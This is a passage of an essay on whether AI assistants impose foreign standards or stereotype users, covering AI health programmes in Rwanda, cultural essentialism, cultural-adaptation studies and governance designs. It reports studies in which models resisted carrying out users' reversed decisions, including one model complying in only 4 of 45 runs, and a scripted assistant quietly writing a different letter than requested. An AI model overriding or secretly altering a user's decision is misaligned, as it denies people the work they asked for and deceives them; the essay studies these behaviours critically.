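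Choosing AI also leaves out other ways of meeting the need, because a ministry that would rather hire nurses can't spend software credits on their salaries. TechTrendsKE's *The Gates Foundation Brings OpenAI Into African Health Systems* points out that the programme followed the closure of USAID, the American aid agency, and cuts by other Western governments. In September the Gates Foundation promised at least $1 billion over two years for AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Bishop reports in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (2026) that the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, admitted AI could not make up for the billions governments had cut from global health.

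Data can also give an incomplete picture of need. Wits University's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026) warns that an apparently objective assessment may really show which people can reach a clinic and which clinics have digital systems. The records may contain the least information about people who most need care, such as someone who lives a day's walk from the nearest clinic.

### Who describes the relationship?

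OpenAI's announcement presents the company as supporting African leaders and medical experts. Bill Gates said in Rwanda in July that "we should bring AI to those in need", according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). He also said that leaving AI to the market would be "a great injustice". "Those in need" sounds a little like the passive people Noxolo and her colleagues describe. But Gates also called for tools that suit local languages and health problems, and gave an African university a key role in adapting them.

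In February, Anthropic signed a three-year agreement with Rwanda on health, education and public services. Ayantola Alayande of the Global Center on AI Governance, interviewed for Harris's *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future — or its dependence?* (2026), called the announcement's language "a nice way to put market capture" and objected that Rwanda's public-sector programmers would train on one company's tools. Paula Ingabire, the country's technology minister, said in a news release that Rwanda aimed to design and deploy AI "with an emphasis on our context".

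People give different accounts of the relationship, as Narayan would expect, but they don't divide neatly into givers and receivers of care. Sofi (2026), in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda’s Government. But Who is Accountable?*, describes Rwanda as making "a calculated bet" that attracting technology companies early will bring further investment. This description is very different from the colonial portrayal of subjects as childlike. A minister can use the company's language of partnership for her own purposes.

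Narayan's point about the audience is harder to test. OpenAI's Sam Altman said at the launch that AI would become "a societal marvel" only if people found ways to use it to improve lives. This could be true, and it could also reassure employees, regulators and customers in rich countries that the company is doing good. We can't tell from a press release how much of the programme exists to comfort its sponsors, but the programme's budget might give some idea.

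Nurses and patients have had much less chance than ministers, donors and researchers to describe the programme in public. Patten and Ferguson had to publish their own pamphlet before white Australians would read an Aboriginal account of protection. A patient in a Rwandan village has even less reason to expect OpenAI to hear her account of the programme.

### Who gains?

Patients may benefit a good deal from AI. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, published a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI tool to check their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. Every clinician who had the tool and answered a survey said it improved the care they gave. The study found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards, and one of its sponsors made the underlying model, so the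 findings need to be replicated. But the clinicians' approval counts for more than a donor's prediction because they used the tool every day at work.

Benefits alone don't refute the colonial comparison, because colonial governments also built some hospitals. We also need to know what the giver gains. George (2026), in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, compares AI donations with the old practice of "tied aid", which poor countries had to spend on the donor's own goods. Estimates suggest that this raised project costs by 15 to 30%. Free credits that work with only one supplier can have a similar effect without any obligation to buy. By the time the credits run out, a ministry may have trained its staff and organized its records around the product.

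Horizon 1000 mixes funding with OpenAI's technology, so this risk applies to it. In a separate $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation, Anthropic's half consists of usage credits and technical support. The partners also plan to release data on African languages openly, partly because governments feared being locked in. Open data would reduce the donor's advantage, since a competitor, or Niyonkuru's company, could use it too.

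Health records are another possible gain. George describes an American agreement that gives US officials direct access to nine of Uganda's national health data systems for seven years. The agreement calls for officials to share only aggregated data without names. It shows how a health programme can give a richer country something valuable that patients never offered, but it is a deal between governments and doesn't show that OpenAI receives patients' records through Horizon 1000.

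These arrangements look more like ordinary commercial bargaining than a sugar plantation. Companies can want both a foothold in a growing market and fewer children to die of malaria. Narayan's account allows for such mixed motives. She objects when talk of care hides the self-interest.

### Who can refuse?

African states can refuse, and sometimes do. Kenya expelled World, a company Altman co-founded, after it offered people about $49 in cryptocurrency to have their eyes scanned. Kenyan authorities accused the company in 2023 of misusing data, which it denied. Kenyans have also gone to court over a health deal that gives the United States access to their country's health information systems. In October 2026, the Court of Appeal let the government proceed with the deal while the challenge continued.

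Colonial subjects had no comparable options. In 1931 the Belgian administration in Rwanda deposed King Musinga, who had resisted both its influence and conversion to Christianity. OpenAI has no such power over Rwanda's current president, Paul Kagame, who can look for another AI supplier.

He may find that leaving costs more than joining did. Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda isn't binding, but Sofi argues that the dependence it creates will last, because officials are already designing the health ministry's work around Anthropic's model. George notes that the public announcement doesn't explain what prices will apply after the free credits end or how Rwanda could move to another provider. Sofi compares Rwanda's dependence to Africa's reliance on Huawei, the Chinese company that built about 70% of the continent's 4G networks, which some governments now find too expensive to replace.

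Patients have fewer options than presidents. Suppose Vestine, a Rwandan farmer, takes her feverish son to a clinic where one nurse sees everybody. The nurse enters his symptoms into an AI tool, which recommends sending him to the district hospital. Vestine can't pay for the journey until she sells her beans on Friday. She needs to know whether he can safely wait, what to watch for, and whether anyone could treat him locally. The tool may be very useful if the nurse has time to ask it these questions. If the nurse only repeats the recommendation, Vestine can refuse it, but she can't choose a clinic that works differently.

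### Without conquest

Horizon 1000 lacks the violence of colonial rule, and that difference matters. Colonial rulers could jail people who rejected their help, and in New South Wales officials could take away their children. Calling Horizon 1000 colonial in that sense would be unfair to the Rwandans who asked for it and would understate what Musinga's subjects endured. Critics in rich countries would also repeat a colonial habit if they assumed that an African minister who welcomes AI must have been fooled.

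The comparison also doesn't fit most private conversations with an assistant. The woman in Lagos can close the app when it tells her to set boundaries with her parents. The measured slant of such advice is a good reason to complain about imposed standards, but she is not under foreign rule.

The programme's sponsors could defend it with Narayan's own example of neglected daughters. Helping can be paternalistic, but if companies offered their best tools to rich hospitals and let Rwandan clinics wait, they would be showing partiality by treating some people's children as worth less care. According to Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Rwanda to pilot $50 million AI health initiative* (2026), Gates makes roughly this case when he writes that people in poorer places "shouldn't have to wait decades" for new technology. Anupam Chander, a law professor quoted by Harris, also welcomes access to advanced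 models as a way to keep African countries from falling further behind.

But in the same example Narayan wanted changes that would give daughters a stronger position, rather than asking parents to be more generous. For clinics, that could mean records a ministry can take to another supplier, tools in Kinyarwanda, and a public contract that journalists and patients' groups can read. OpenAI promises to measure the programme by "what meaningfully improves care". Rwandan patients and nurses should help decide what that means, since otherwise a company in San Francisco could bring them something useful and still alone decide whether it had worked.

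A government's request doesn't fully answer this worry. European powers often ruled through local kings and chiefs, whose agreement didn't mean their subjects had agreed. Rwanda's government has done a great deal for public health, but it tolerates little organised opposition, so its people may find it hard to object to a programme their president supports. If the tool keeps sending children like Vestine's to a hospital their parents can't reach, the ministry will find out only if nurses can report it without getting into trouble.

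## Can adapting to a culture become stereotyping?

Suppose the developer of an AI tool for Rwandan clinics tells it that Rwandans want their relatives to take part in medical decisions. This may suit many patients, but one of Vestine's neighbours may want to keep her diagnosis from her brothers. The developer will have guessed wrongly about her before she has said anything.

An assistant imposes a standard if it gives everyone the advice that suits Americans, but it can also do so by giving every Rwandan the advice that suits a typical Rwandan. Critics call the mistake behind the second case cultural essentialism, which means treating a culture as uniform and fixed and assuming that its members have its supposed traits.

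### Cultures as packages

Uma Narayan, who had earlier described how colonisers presented their rule as care, criticised this kind of stereotyping in *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998). Feminists were learning not to treat the problems of privileged Western women as every woman's, but Narayan worried that some were replacing false claims about "all women" with equally false claims about "Indian women" or "Muslim women".

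She also thought this repeated a colonial habit. Colonisers usually insisted that they were sharply different from the people they ruled, and they described liberty and equality as Western values while Western countries practised slavery.

In a short restatement, *Undoing the 'package picture' of cultures* (2004), Narayan compares the essentialist view to a set of sealed packages, each with its own distinctive contents. The boundaries between real cultures are less clear. The ancient Greeks didn't think of themselves as Western, and people began to speak of "Indian culture" in connection with Britain joining many territories into British India. People within a culture also disagree with one another, and a Western feminist may have more in common with an Indian feminist than with her conservative neighbours.

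Powerful members of a group often decide what counts as its tradition. They accept some changes as harmless and condemn others as betrayal, which Narayan calls "selective labelling". She reports that people in Sierra Leone had given up nearly all the initiation rites that used to precede female circumcision because they no longer had the time or money. Yet they still saw the cutting itself as crucial to preserving tradition. A model that learns about traditions from written sources may learn which customs influential people chose to defend.

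Chandra Talpade Mohanty made a related complaint in the 1980s. In *Under Western Eyes*, she examined a series of books about women in the third world and found that they portrayed an "average third world woman" who was poor, uneducated, family-oriented and bound by tradition. The portrayal implied that Western women, by contrast, were educated and free to make their own decisions. One of the books was called *Women of Africa: Roots of Oppression*, and Mohanty wondered whether anyone in 1984 would write *Women of Europe: Roots of Oppression*.

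Mohanty objects to writers who assume that the "women of Africa" are all dependent or powerless before looking at their circumstances, though she doesn't object to the phrase as a description of where people live. Her criticism also applies to third world writers who use the same methods, so hiring a few local staff wouldn't necessarily protect a developer from it.

Some philosophers want to keep the idea of distinct cultures. Patten (2011), in *Rethinking Culture*, defines a culture as what people share when the same formative context has shaped them. On this definition, two sisters could go through the same schools and courts, disagree about nearly everything, and still share a culture. An assistant that knew where they grew up could infer something about what they had lived through but much less about what they want.

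### Universal standards without one way of life

If cultures contain so much disagreement, nobody can determine what is right for a woman from her culture's rules. But outsiders who judge by their own standards may impose those standards on her. The philosopher Serene Khader tries to avoid both mistakes in her 2019 book, *Decolonizing Universalism*. She holds that sexist oppression is wrong everywhere, and defines oppression as social conditions that systematically disadvantage one group relative to another. But she also holds that what counts as an advantage depends on the place.

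In a review of Khader's *Decolonizing Universalism*, Stock describes some of Khader's examples. A job may make a British wife more independent, but elsewhere a husband may use his wife's job as a reason to do less at home, or spend her earnings on supporting another wife. Leaving the community may be a woman's best way to escape a violent husband, but it may ruin a woman whose welfare depends on her relatives. Khader does accept a few universal goods, including literacy, freedom from violence and control over whether to have children.

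Stock thinks *Decolonizing Universalism* leaves activists almost unable to act, because nearly everything they could do would help some women and harm others. This is less of a problem for an assistant advising one person, who can say which harms she would accept. Herr (2019), in another review of the book, objects that Khader takes her universal list largely from human rights, which many critics consider Western. Herr also thinks Khader allows that outsiders can judge women's oppression better than the women themselves can. That objection matters more for an assistant, because the woman is there to give her own account.

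In *Doing Non-Ideal Theory About Gender in the Global Context*, Khader (2021) commits to testing her moral views against criticism from other countries and evidence from the qualitative social sciences. A developer may benefit from testing its list of universal standards in the same way, though it would still have to decide which critics to believe.

### How developers adapt an assistant

The easiest way to adapt a model to a culture is to tell it to answer as someone from a particular country would. When Tao and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's models, the models' survey answers usually moved closer to those of the country's people. But for 19–29% of countries and territories, the answers did not improve or got worse. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for better instructions. In most of the settings tested, these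 brought the models' answers closer to the national ones than handwritten instructions did.

Telling a model to adopt a cultural identity can also exaggerate that group's loyalties. *I Am Not Them* (2024) reports that older models given such an identity promoted the group's values and rejected other groups' values more strongly.

An assistant can adapt without instruction by inferring the user's culture from their name or language. Siddhesh Pawar and colleagues reported in 2025 that models made strong assumptions about users' cultural identity from their names, even when users only wanted a suggestion. A name is a poor guide to how someone lives, since people marry, convert and move abroad. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) warns that results vary with the cue researchers use, so a test based on names may not predict what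 happens when users state their background.

The language of a conversation is an unreliable cue to culture in the same way, because a Kenyan and a Canadian may both write in English. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) also suggests that some of the cultural shifts that language seems to produce are statistical artefacts.

Developers can also change the model itself, either by fine-tuning it (training it further on local examples) or by building a national model largely from local text. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) points out that training a model from scratch for one culture is expensive, and that a product with a varied user base might need several. Local models can also fit poorly, as the Indian models that underestimated ableism did.

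### What adapted models produce

A picture of a culture can be narrow without being a stereotype. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) calls any such narrowing "flattening" and reserves "stereotyping" for pictures reduced to stock descriptions. An image generator that puts the same street in every picture of Lagos flattens the city, and it also stereotypes the city if that street is always poor and chaotic.

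*Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) tested for flattening by having models adapt maths problems to local cultures. The models changed names, foods and places, but used the same few repeatedly. Variety fell in all 21 combinations of language and model. The average loss was small, at about 0.2 bits, which is roughly equivalent to shortening a list of equally common choices by 13%. Children can still learn division from problems that all mention the same dish.

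Narrowing matters more when a model has to represent what people value. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 people's answers to 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and put the same questions to seven models. The models received either no information about the person, a short profile, or a conversation built from that profile. The profile listed the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.

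Profiles brought five of the seven models closer to the person's own answers, but GPT-5.1's average correlation with those answers rose only from 0.58 to 0.61, where 1 would be a perfect match. Zhong and colleagues also checked how often a model's answers were closer than the person's own to the typical answers of the person's group. Another member of the group would be closer about half the time, but GPT-5.1 was closer for 81% of people and Qwen2.5-72B for 83%. A smaller Qwen model was closer for 69%, even though the profiles made it less accurate.

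"Stereotyping" is a slightly harsh word for this. If someone knows only a stranger's age, job and continent, the best guess about her values will be close to her group's average. The experiment mainly shows how little can be learned about a person from such a profile. An assistant makes a mistake if it treats the guess as knowledge of her.

Replacing the profile with a conversation about careers or investments moved GPT-5.1's answers away from the group without bringing them closer to the individual. Its answers were nearer to the group for only 32% of people, but their correlation with people's own answers fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, slightly lower than when the model had no information about them. This is perhaps because a conversation about pensions contains little information about someone's religion. Another model simulated the users in these conversations, but a check with 80 real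 conversations found a similar movement away from the group in three of four models.

Memory could make the problem worse. In a preliminary test, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the profile along with statements of values drawn from the survey, presented as memories. The share of people for whom the model was closer to the group rose from 81% to 93%.

In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six small open models on survey answers from 14 countries, then asked them to answer as particular people from those countries. After fine-tuning, all six models matched real respondents better on average, but they also began giving nearly the same answers for everyone. On a measure of how much answers differ between countries, real people scored 37.9. Every model scored at least 17.5 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterward.

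When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, about 54% of the real respondents said they trusted them somewhat. Nearly all the models trained to be culturally aware answered "Do not trust very much" every time, across 14 countries. That answer is near the middle of the scale, and the scoring gave partial credit for near misses, so a model could score well on average by always choosing it.

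For one Nigerian profile, training made the match worse in every family of models. In the Qwen models, the match score fell from 51.5 to 37.6 out of 100. This is one profile, and the models are much weaker than the leading assistants, but a developer who looked only at the average score would have counted the training as a success.

### More than a list of facts

In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) doubt that developers can fix these problems just by collecting better facts about each culture. They surveyed 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that 36% used nationality to stand for culture. In 28% of the papers, the researchers admitted that their own categories were too coarse to capture differences within groups.

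Many datasets consist of statements that a belief is widely accepted in a particular group. Researchers often extract these statements from websites where people discuss cultures, and Zhou and colleagues argue that this method can only collect stereotypes. For example, someone in the American Midwest may ask for a "pop", but the statement that Midwesterners say "pop" comes from people who noticed the habit and thought it worth mentioning. A model trained on such statements learns what people say about Midwesterners and misses anything nobody thinks to mention.

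These descriptions can also become outdated. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and hospitable, an image that comes from the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or universities.

Zhou and colleagues still see some use for such data. They suggest that developers adapt one product for a specific audience instead of aiming for general cultural competence. A recipe app can safely suggest local ingredients. A health chatbot might do better to avoid assumptions about its users' cultures, and its developer may find that users' understanding of medical language matters more than their nationality.

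### One rule, two rules or a question

Suppose 60% of people in country A want their family involved in a medical decision, and 40% do in country B. An assistant helps 100 people from each country prepare for a hospital appointment. It can plan for the family to be involved or for the patient to decide alone. The table uses these invented numbers to count the people who get a plan they don't want.

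| Rule | Wrong in A | Wrong in B | Wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides alone | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Everyone involves their family | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Family in A, alone in B | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Ask, if one answer in ten is misleading | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Any single rule is wrong for half of the users. Going by nationality is better, but still wrong for 40% of users in each country. If the company had previously assumed that everyone decides alone, switching to nationality would make no difference in B. In A, it would help 60 people and give the wrong plan to 40 who used to get the right one. Those 40 would have good reason to feel that the assistant had begun to stereotype them.

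Asking does much better here, even though some people will misunderstand the question or give the answer they think is expected. The nationality rule would do as well only if 40% of the answers were misleading. But if 95% of people in A and 5% in B wanted their family involved, the nationality rule would be wrong for only 5% of users, while asking would still be wrong for the 10% who give misleading answers. So group information is most useful when groups differ greatly or when there is no time to ask.

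The two kinds of mistake may also do different amounts of harm. If a plan leaves out a patient's sister, the patient can ask the assistant to add her. But if the assistant drafts a message telling the patient's family about her diagnosis and she sends it without thinking, she can't take it back. This is a reason for the assistant to start with privacy even in A, as long as it readily offers to include the family.

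### Why ignoring the group doesn't solve the problem

An assistant that ignored where its users come from would fall back on its defaults, which may not suit them. In the table, a company based in B might easily have chosen "everyone decides alone" as the default because its own staff found this normal, and 60% of the people in A would have got the wrong plan.

Real models seem to have such a starting point. When Zhong and colleagues gave seven models no information about the person, their answers resembled one another, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.93. Earlier studies had found that models' unprompted answers were closer to those of Western countries. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) therefore argues that models should reason about culture. Mohanty's criticism also applies to an assistant that ignores culture, because such an assistant treats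 one group as the unstated standard and leaves everyone else to explain how they differ.

An assistant can more safely use information about a user's group to understand her circumstances than to infer her wishes. It can learn from local knowledge whether hospitals expect relatives to bring food, whether a doctor will speak to a patient alone, and what she would risk by defying her father, but not whether she wants to defy him.

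### A user who disagrees with her group

Suppose Bisi, another eldest daughter in Lagos, has a job offer in Toronto and wants to take it. She tells an assistant that her parents object and asks for help writing her acceptance. The developer has adapted the assistant for Nigeria after complaints that its advice was too individualist. It suggests that she wait until her family agrees, because respect for elders is important in her culture.

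Bisi knows what her parents think, and she has already said what she wants. The reply imposes a standard on her, as the talk of boundaries did on the woman who wanted to stay, and delaying her letter is just as paternalistic. The reply also takes sides in an argument among Nigerians. Some parents would be proud to send their eldest child abroad and would rely on the money she sent home, so Bisi could also be doing her duty by going to Toronto. An assistant that calls staying the Nigerian choice does what Narayan calls selective labelling.

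An assistant can also stereotype users from cultures it associates with individual choice. An American man may want his three brothers to decide with him whether to have an operation. An assistant that assumes Americans decide alone might suspect that the brothers are pressuring him. It should have some sign of pressure before raising that suspicion, as it should with a Nigerian user.

Dissent is harder to handle when the user hasn't expressed it. If Bisi had written only that she had an offer and that her parents needed her, the assistant couldn't have told her apart from the woman who wanted to stay. It could ask which way she was leaning, but asking whether she would like to consult her elders first would suggest an answer. Even a neutral question might not help if her brothers read her phone, because she might type what they would want to see. The assistant could describe how people manage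 each choice, including how they arrange their parents' care from abroad, so that she could get useful help without saying which she prefers.

Knowledge of Nigeria could still help Bisi once she has decided to go. In some families an uncle or a pastor speaks to the parents on a child's behalf. The assistant could mention this as something other people have tried, and Bisi would know whether her uncle would take her side.

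## Which designs could keep both dangers in check?

Bisi got bad advice because her assistant's developer had overcorrected for individualism. Most of the proposed remedies run a similar risk because they give someone else, such as the user, the public or a local community, more say over what counts as good help, and these groups can be paternalistic or parochial too.

### Asking first, and warning without refusing

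An assistant that asks what the user wants is less likely to overrule her or to assume that she shares its maker's standards. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, found that asking can have a real drawback, even though it seems to require little of the user, who can answer in a few words.

Yang gave 360 American adults an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. Each wrote a letter urging others to invest, with help from an AI assistant whose replies Yang had scripted. Then the lead investor withdrew $6,000, and all the participants chose to pull out too and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant responded in one of six ways.

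| Assistant's response | Sent any letter | Sent a letter that cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly resisted, citing their earlier work together | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Questioned it by quoting the user's own earlier reason | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Quietly wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 86.7% | 11.7% |

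Asking permission to give a view stopped about as many people as open resistance did, although anyone who insisted got the letter immediately. Some of them may have been glad of the pause, since even when the assistant simply wrote the letter, 43.3% of participants said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. The experiment can't show who decided better, because the money and the company were invented. Yang suggests saving such questions for high-stakes decisions. By that standard, an assistant could reasonably ask the woman in Lagos once whether she is sure about giving up a job, but it shouldn't ask before shortening an email.

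The swapped letter is the most worrying result. Three quarters of that group sent it, and its members rated the assistant as no more questioning than one that had obeyed. Eleven of those who sent it said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. An assistant that adds an evening meal to Ines's fasting plan without telling her does much the same thing. Yang wants assistants to disclose any such change outside the document and to get the user's explicit approval.

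Warning the user and then helping avoids both the delay and the deception, and some models can do it. In another of Yang's tests, a simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing the removal of an employee called Alex, then reversed course and asked for a letter or announcement reflecting the new decision. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 runs and gave its opinion when asked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in four. When Claude and four of the other models received the requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote every document, so the history seems to have caused the resistance. But when a simulated founder decided against taking a company public, only 9 of 90 replies from the six models carried out the decision as stated.

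A warning also reflects somebody's idea of what is worth worrying about. If an assistant warns the woman in Lagos that she lacks boundaries and then writes her letter, it has avoided paternalism but is just as parochial as before.

### Limits that users set

Yang also collected public reports from users. In one, a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete section, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Without that instruction, the same refusal would have been paternalistic.

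Users need to be able to lift such a rule, because the programmer might have a deadline that night or might no longer care about learning. When a user sets a limit, the assistant could ask whether she wants to be able to lift it at once or only the next day. The answer would have settled how to respond to the man who asked for help with drinking less and later wanted a cocktail recipe.

These limits do less to prevent imposed standards, because a user who never sets any keeps the maker's defaults. They can also be used to impose another person's standards. A controlling husband could set them on his wife's account, and the assistant would mistake them for her wishes.

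### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers have legal duties to the people they serve, partly because those people can't easily check their work. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose similar "fiduciary" duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality for AI that interprets brain signals. Someone who moves a robotic arm with her thoughts can't see how the system interprets them, or whether it nudges her towards what suits a third party. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would build the duties into the system with a "guardian model" and support those duties with legislation and oversight bodies.

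This design is for brain-computer interfaces, so it provides no evidence about chat assistants, whose users can at least read the replies. Yang's swapped letter suggests that reading them isn't always enough. Unlike better questions, a duty of loyalty would also address a company's interest in keeping users dependent.

Fiduciary duties could worsen both dangers, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want the systems to act in users' best interests, but guardians have used the same standard to make decisions for disabled people. A lawyer who follows her client's instructions is a safer model than a guardian. Loyalty is also a kind of partiality. A lawyer can concentrate on her own client because the other side usually has a lawyer too, but when Bisi asks an assistant about leaving, nobody speaks for her younger siblings.

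### Asking the public

Companies train models on people's judgments about which answers are better. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many of these judgments come from a very small pool of people, sometimes inside the company.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-governmental organisation, sought broader input by inviting about 1,000 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, gender, income and geography, to contribute principles for a model (Abiri, *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, 2026). Participants proposed principles or voted on them through Polis, an online platform (*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The organisers kept statements that won enough agreement within the different opinion groups, then reworded them as instructions to choose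 the response that is "more X". The model trained on these principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

This spreads the power to set standards but doesn't remove it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the chosen principles govern the model even when the person using it voted against them. Requiring agreement within several groups helps, but it probably favours principles that nobody strongly objects to, and these won't help a model decide what to tell an eldest daughter. The participants also chose rules without knowing how the rules would affect them. That may have made their choices fairer, but in Tronto's terms they were helping to plan care that they hadn't yet received.

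OpenAI consulted more widely for *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, ranked four possible replies to each of several prompts. A model applying OpenAI's Model Spec ranked the same replies and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% average could mean that every participant disagreed with a fifth of the model's rankings, or that a fifth of the participants disagreed with nearly all of them. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, without first checking the final wording with the participants. The participants were consulted, but OpenAI made the final decisions throughout.

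Other researchers collect preferences that any developer can use. The PRISM dataset has preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, although *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that the participants are disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 models. Raters can't choose advice that no reply offers, so the researchers had models produce deliberately different replies. They published 233,319 comparisons.

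*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned answers from an international values survey into about 500,000 synthetic comparisons representing 20 countries. Training on them brought models closer to the target countries' values, cutting the average error by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the new replies more representative of their national values. The data preserves some of the disagreement within each country, but a developer who trains a model to represent Nigeria's values could still easily end up with the assistant that told Bisi to wait.

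### Keeping disagreement on record

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) want the constitutions of public-minded national models, such as a Danish one, to show where people disagree. A provision is "settled" if deliberation produces agreement, "underdetermined" if the drafters deliberately leave the matter open, and "contested" if informed people still disagree about values along social lines. A contested provision has a main version and one or more minority versions with equal standing, all written by the same body so that nobody drafts the losing side's text carelessly. On a contested point, the assistant might describe the range of views, use the minority version where it fits, or refer the matter to a person.

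Beltoft and colleagues tested the process in a simulation, with a committee of 50 developers and citizens deciding on proposals from 1,000 citizens. When developers and citizens held equal numbers of seats, the process withstood attempts to insert harmful rules until more than 55% of the citizens were hostile. When at least three quarters of the citizens were hostile and used a mixture of tactics, the share of adopted rules that were harmless in the median run was 100% if developers held 75% of the seats, 58% if they held half, and zero if they held a quarter.

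The simulation assumed that every developer meant well, so although its result seems to support leaving developers in charge, it can't show what happens when developers are paternalistic. Beltoft and colleagues also acknowledge that reserving so many seats reduces citizens' real power, and that a committee could ignore what the public tells it.

### Many small assistants

In *6-Pack of Care*, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green, of the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, propose changing who runs the assistant. Their "Civic AI" consists of many small systems that communities can own, inspect, correct and switch off. A school might have one and a clinic another. They call each system a Kami, after the Japanese spirits that belong to a particular river or grove. The title refers to six principles, the first four of which come from Tronto and Fisher's phases of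 care.

| Principle | What the people running the system must be able to show |
|---|---|
| Attentiveness | What those closest to a problem see that institutions miss |
| Responsibility | Who answers for the system, and what happens if they fail |
| Competence | That it works in practice and fails safely |
| Responsiveness | That affected people can contest a result and force a repair |
| Solidarity | That people can leave, and that organisations gain by cooperating |
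| Symbiosis | That it stays local and can shut down |

The fourth principle addresses paternalism directly, because it gives care receivers power over the result as well as a chance to comment. Local ownership is meant to prevent a distant company from imposing its standards. Tang and Green say the scheme complements safety work on the largest models. They call a principle "decoration" if it doesn't change who can object or who must answer, which is a useful test. They also concede that a system's local scope doesn't prove that the community controls it.

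Local ownership could make partiality worse. Tronto warned that carers come to prefer the people close to them, and Civic AI gives each assistant its own circle of people. If a town's residents design an assistant to help allocate housing, they may favour their own grown-up children over a family that arrived last month. Tang said in a speech at Oxford in March 2026 that the Kami of a river doesn't manage the forest. Even with that limit, someone has to represent the people downstream.

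### The Taiwanese deliberation

Tang's main example comes from 2024, when scammers were using fake advertisements with AI-generated images of celebrities to cheat people in Taiwan. By Tang's account, the government sent text messages to 200,000 people and chose 447 by lottery to deliberate online in 44 groups. Of the participants, 85% endorsed the main package of recommendations and the rest could accept it. Within a year, scam advertisements impersonating people fell by 94%, which Tang attributes to giving people a voice rather than to "a smarter filter".

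Liu (2024), in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, confirms that the event took place and gives the same figures for recruitment and attendance. But the official topic was how large platforms should use AI to protect the accuracy of information, which is much broader than scam advertising. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports support for each proposal separately. After the discussion, 85.3% of participants thought that platforms should bear the main responsibility, and 86.2% thought that the government should. Support for platform responsibility had been about three points higher beforehand, so deliberation didn't create that agreement. But support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 points to 55.6%. Only 11.7% of participants had no education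 beyond secondary school, so the lottery didn't produce a cross-section of people at risk from scams.

The fall in advertisements also seems real. *United Against Fraud* (2026), from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, reports a 98% drop, from a peak of 38,139 detected in one week of 2024 to about 670 a week in June 2026. Measuring from the worst week makes the fall look larger, and the count covers only advertisements the ministry detected.

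Crediting the deliberation with the fall is much harder. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that a law passed in July 2024 required platforms to verify advertisers and remove fraudulent advertisements within 24 hours of an official notice. Tang says the citizens' ideas went into that law, while the ministry says only that their views correspond to the bill. The ministry also scanned for scams and took reports from the public, and Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and July 2026. At a June 2025 news conference covered by the Taipei Times, the ministry credited AI detection, which is similar to the filter that Tang discounts.

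Even if the deliberation helped, it produced advice about platforms, not an assistant that one community ran for itself. Scams are also easy for a community to agree on, because hardly anyone will defend them. A better test of Civic AI would be a question on which neighbours disagree, such as what to tell a teenager who wants contraception.

### Appeals and seats

Tronto wanted caring institutions to give people a place to argue over needs, and Tang calls for "appeals with bite". An assistant that refuses Ines could tell her which rule it applied and let her ask a person to review it. Beltoft and colleagues would also attach a source to every provision, so that she could dispute the reason as well as the result. Ines may have finished her fast by the time anyone reads her complaint, so a successful appeal should change the rule for the next user. *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes a public tool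 for contesting rules at an earlier stage, which guides people from reading a particular version of an AI bill to publishing their own revision.

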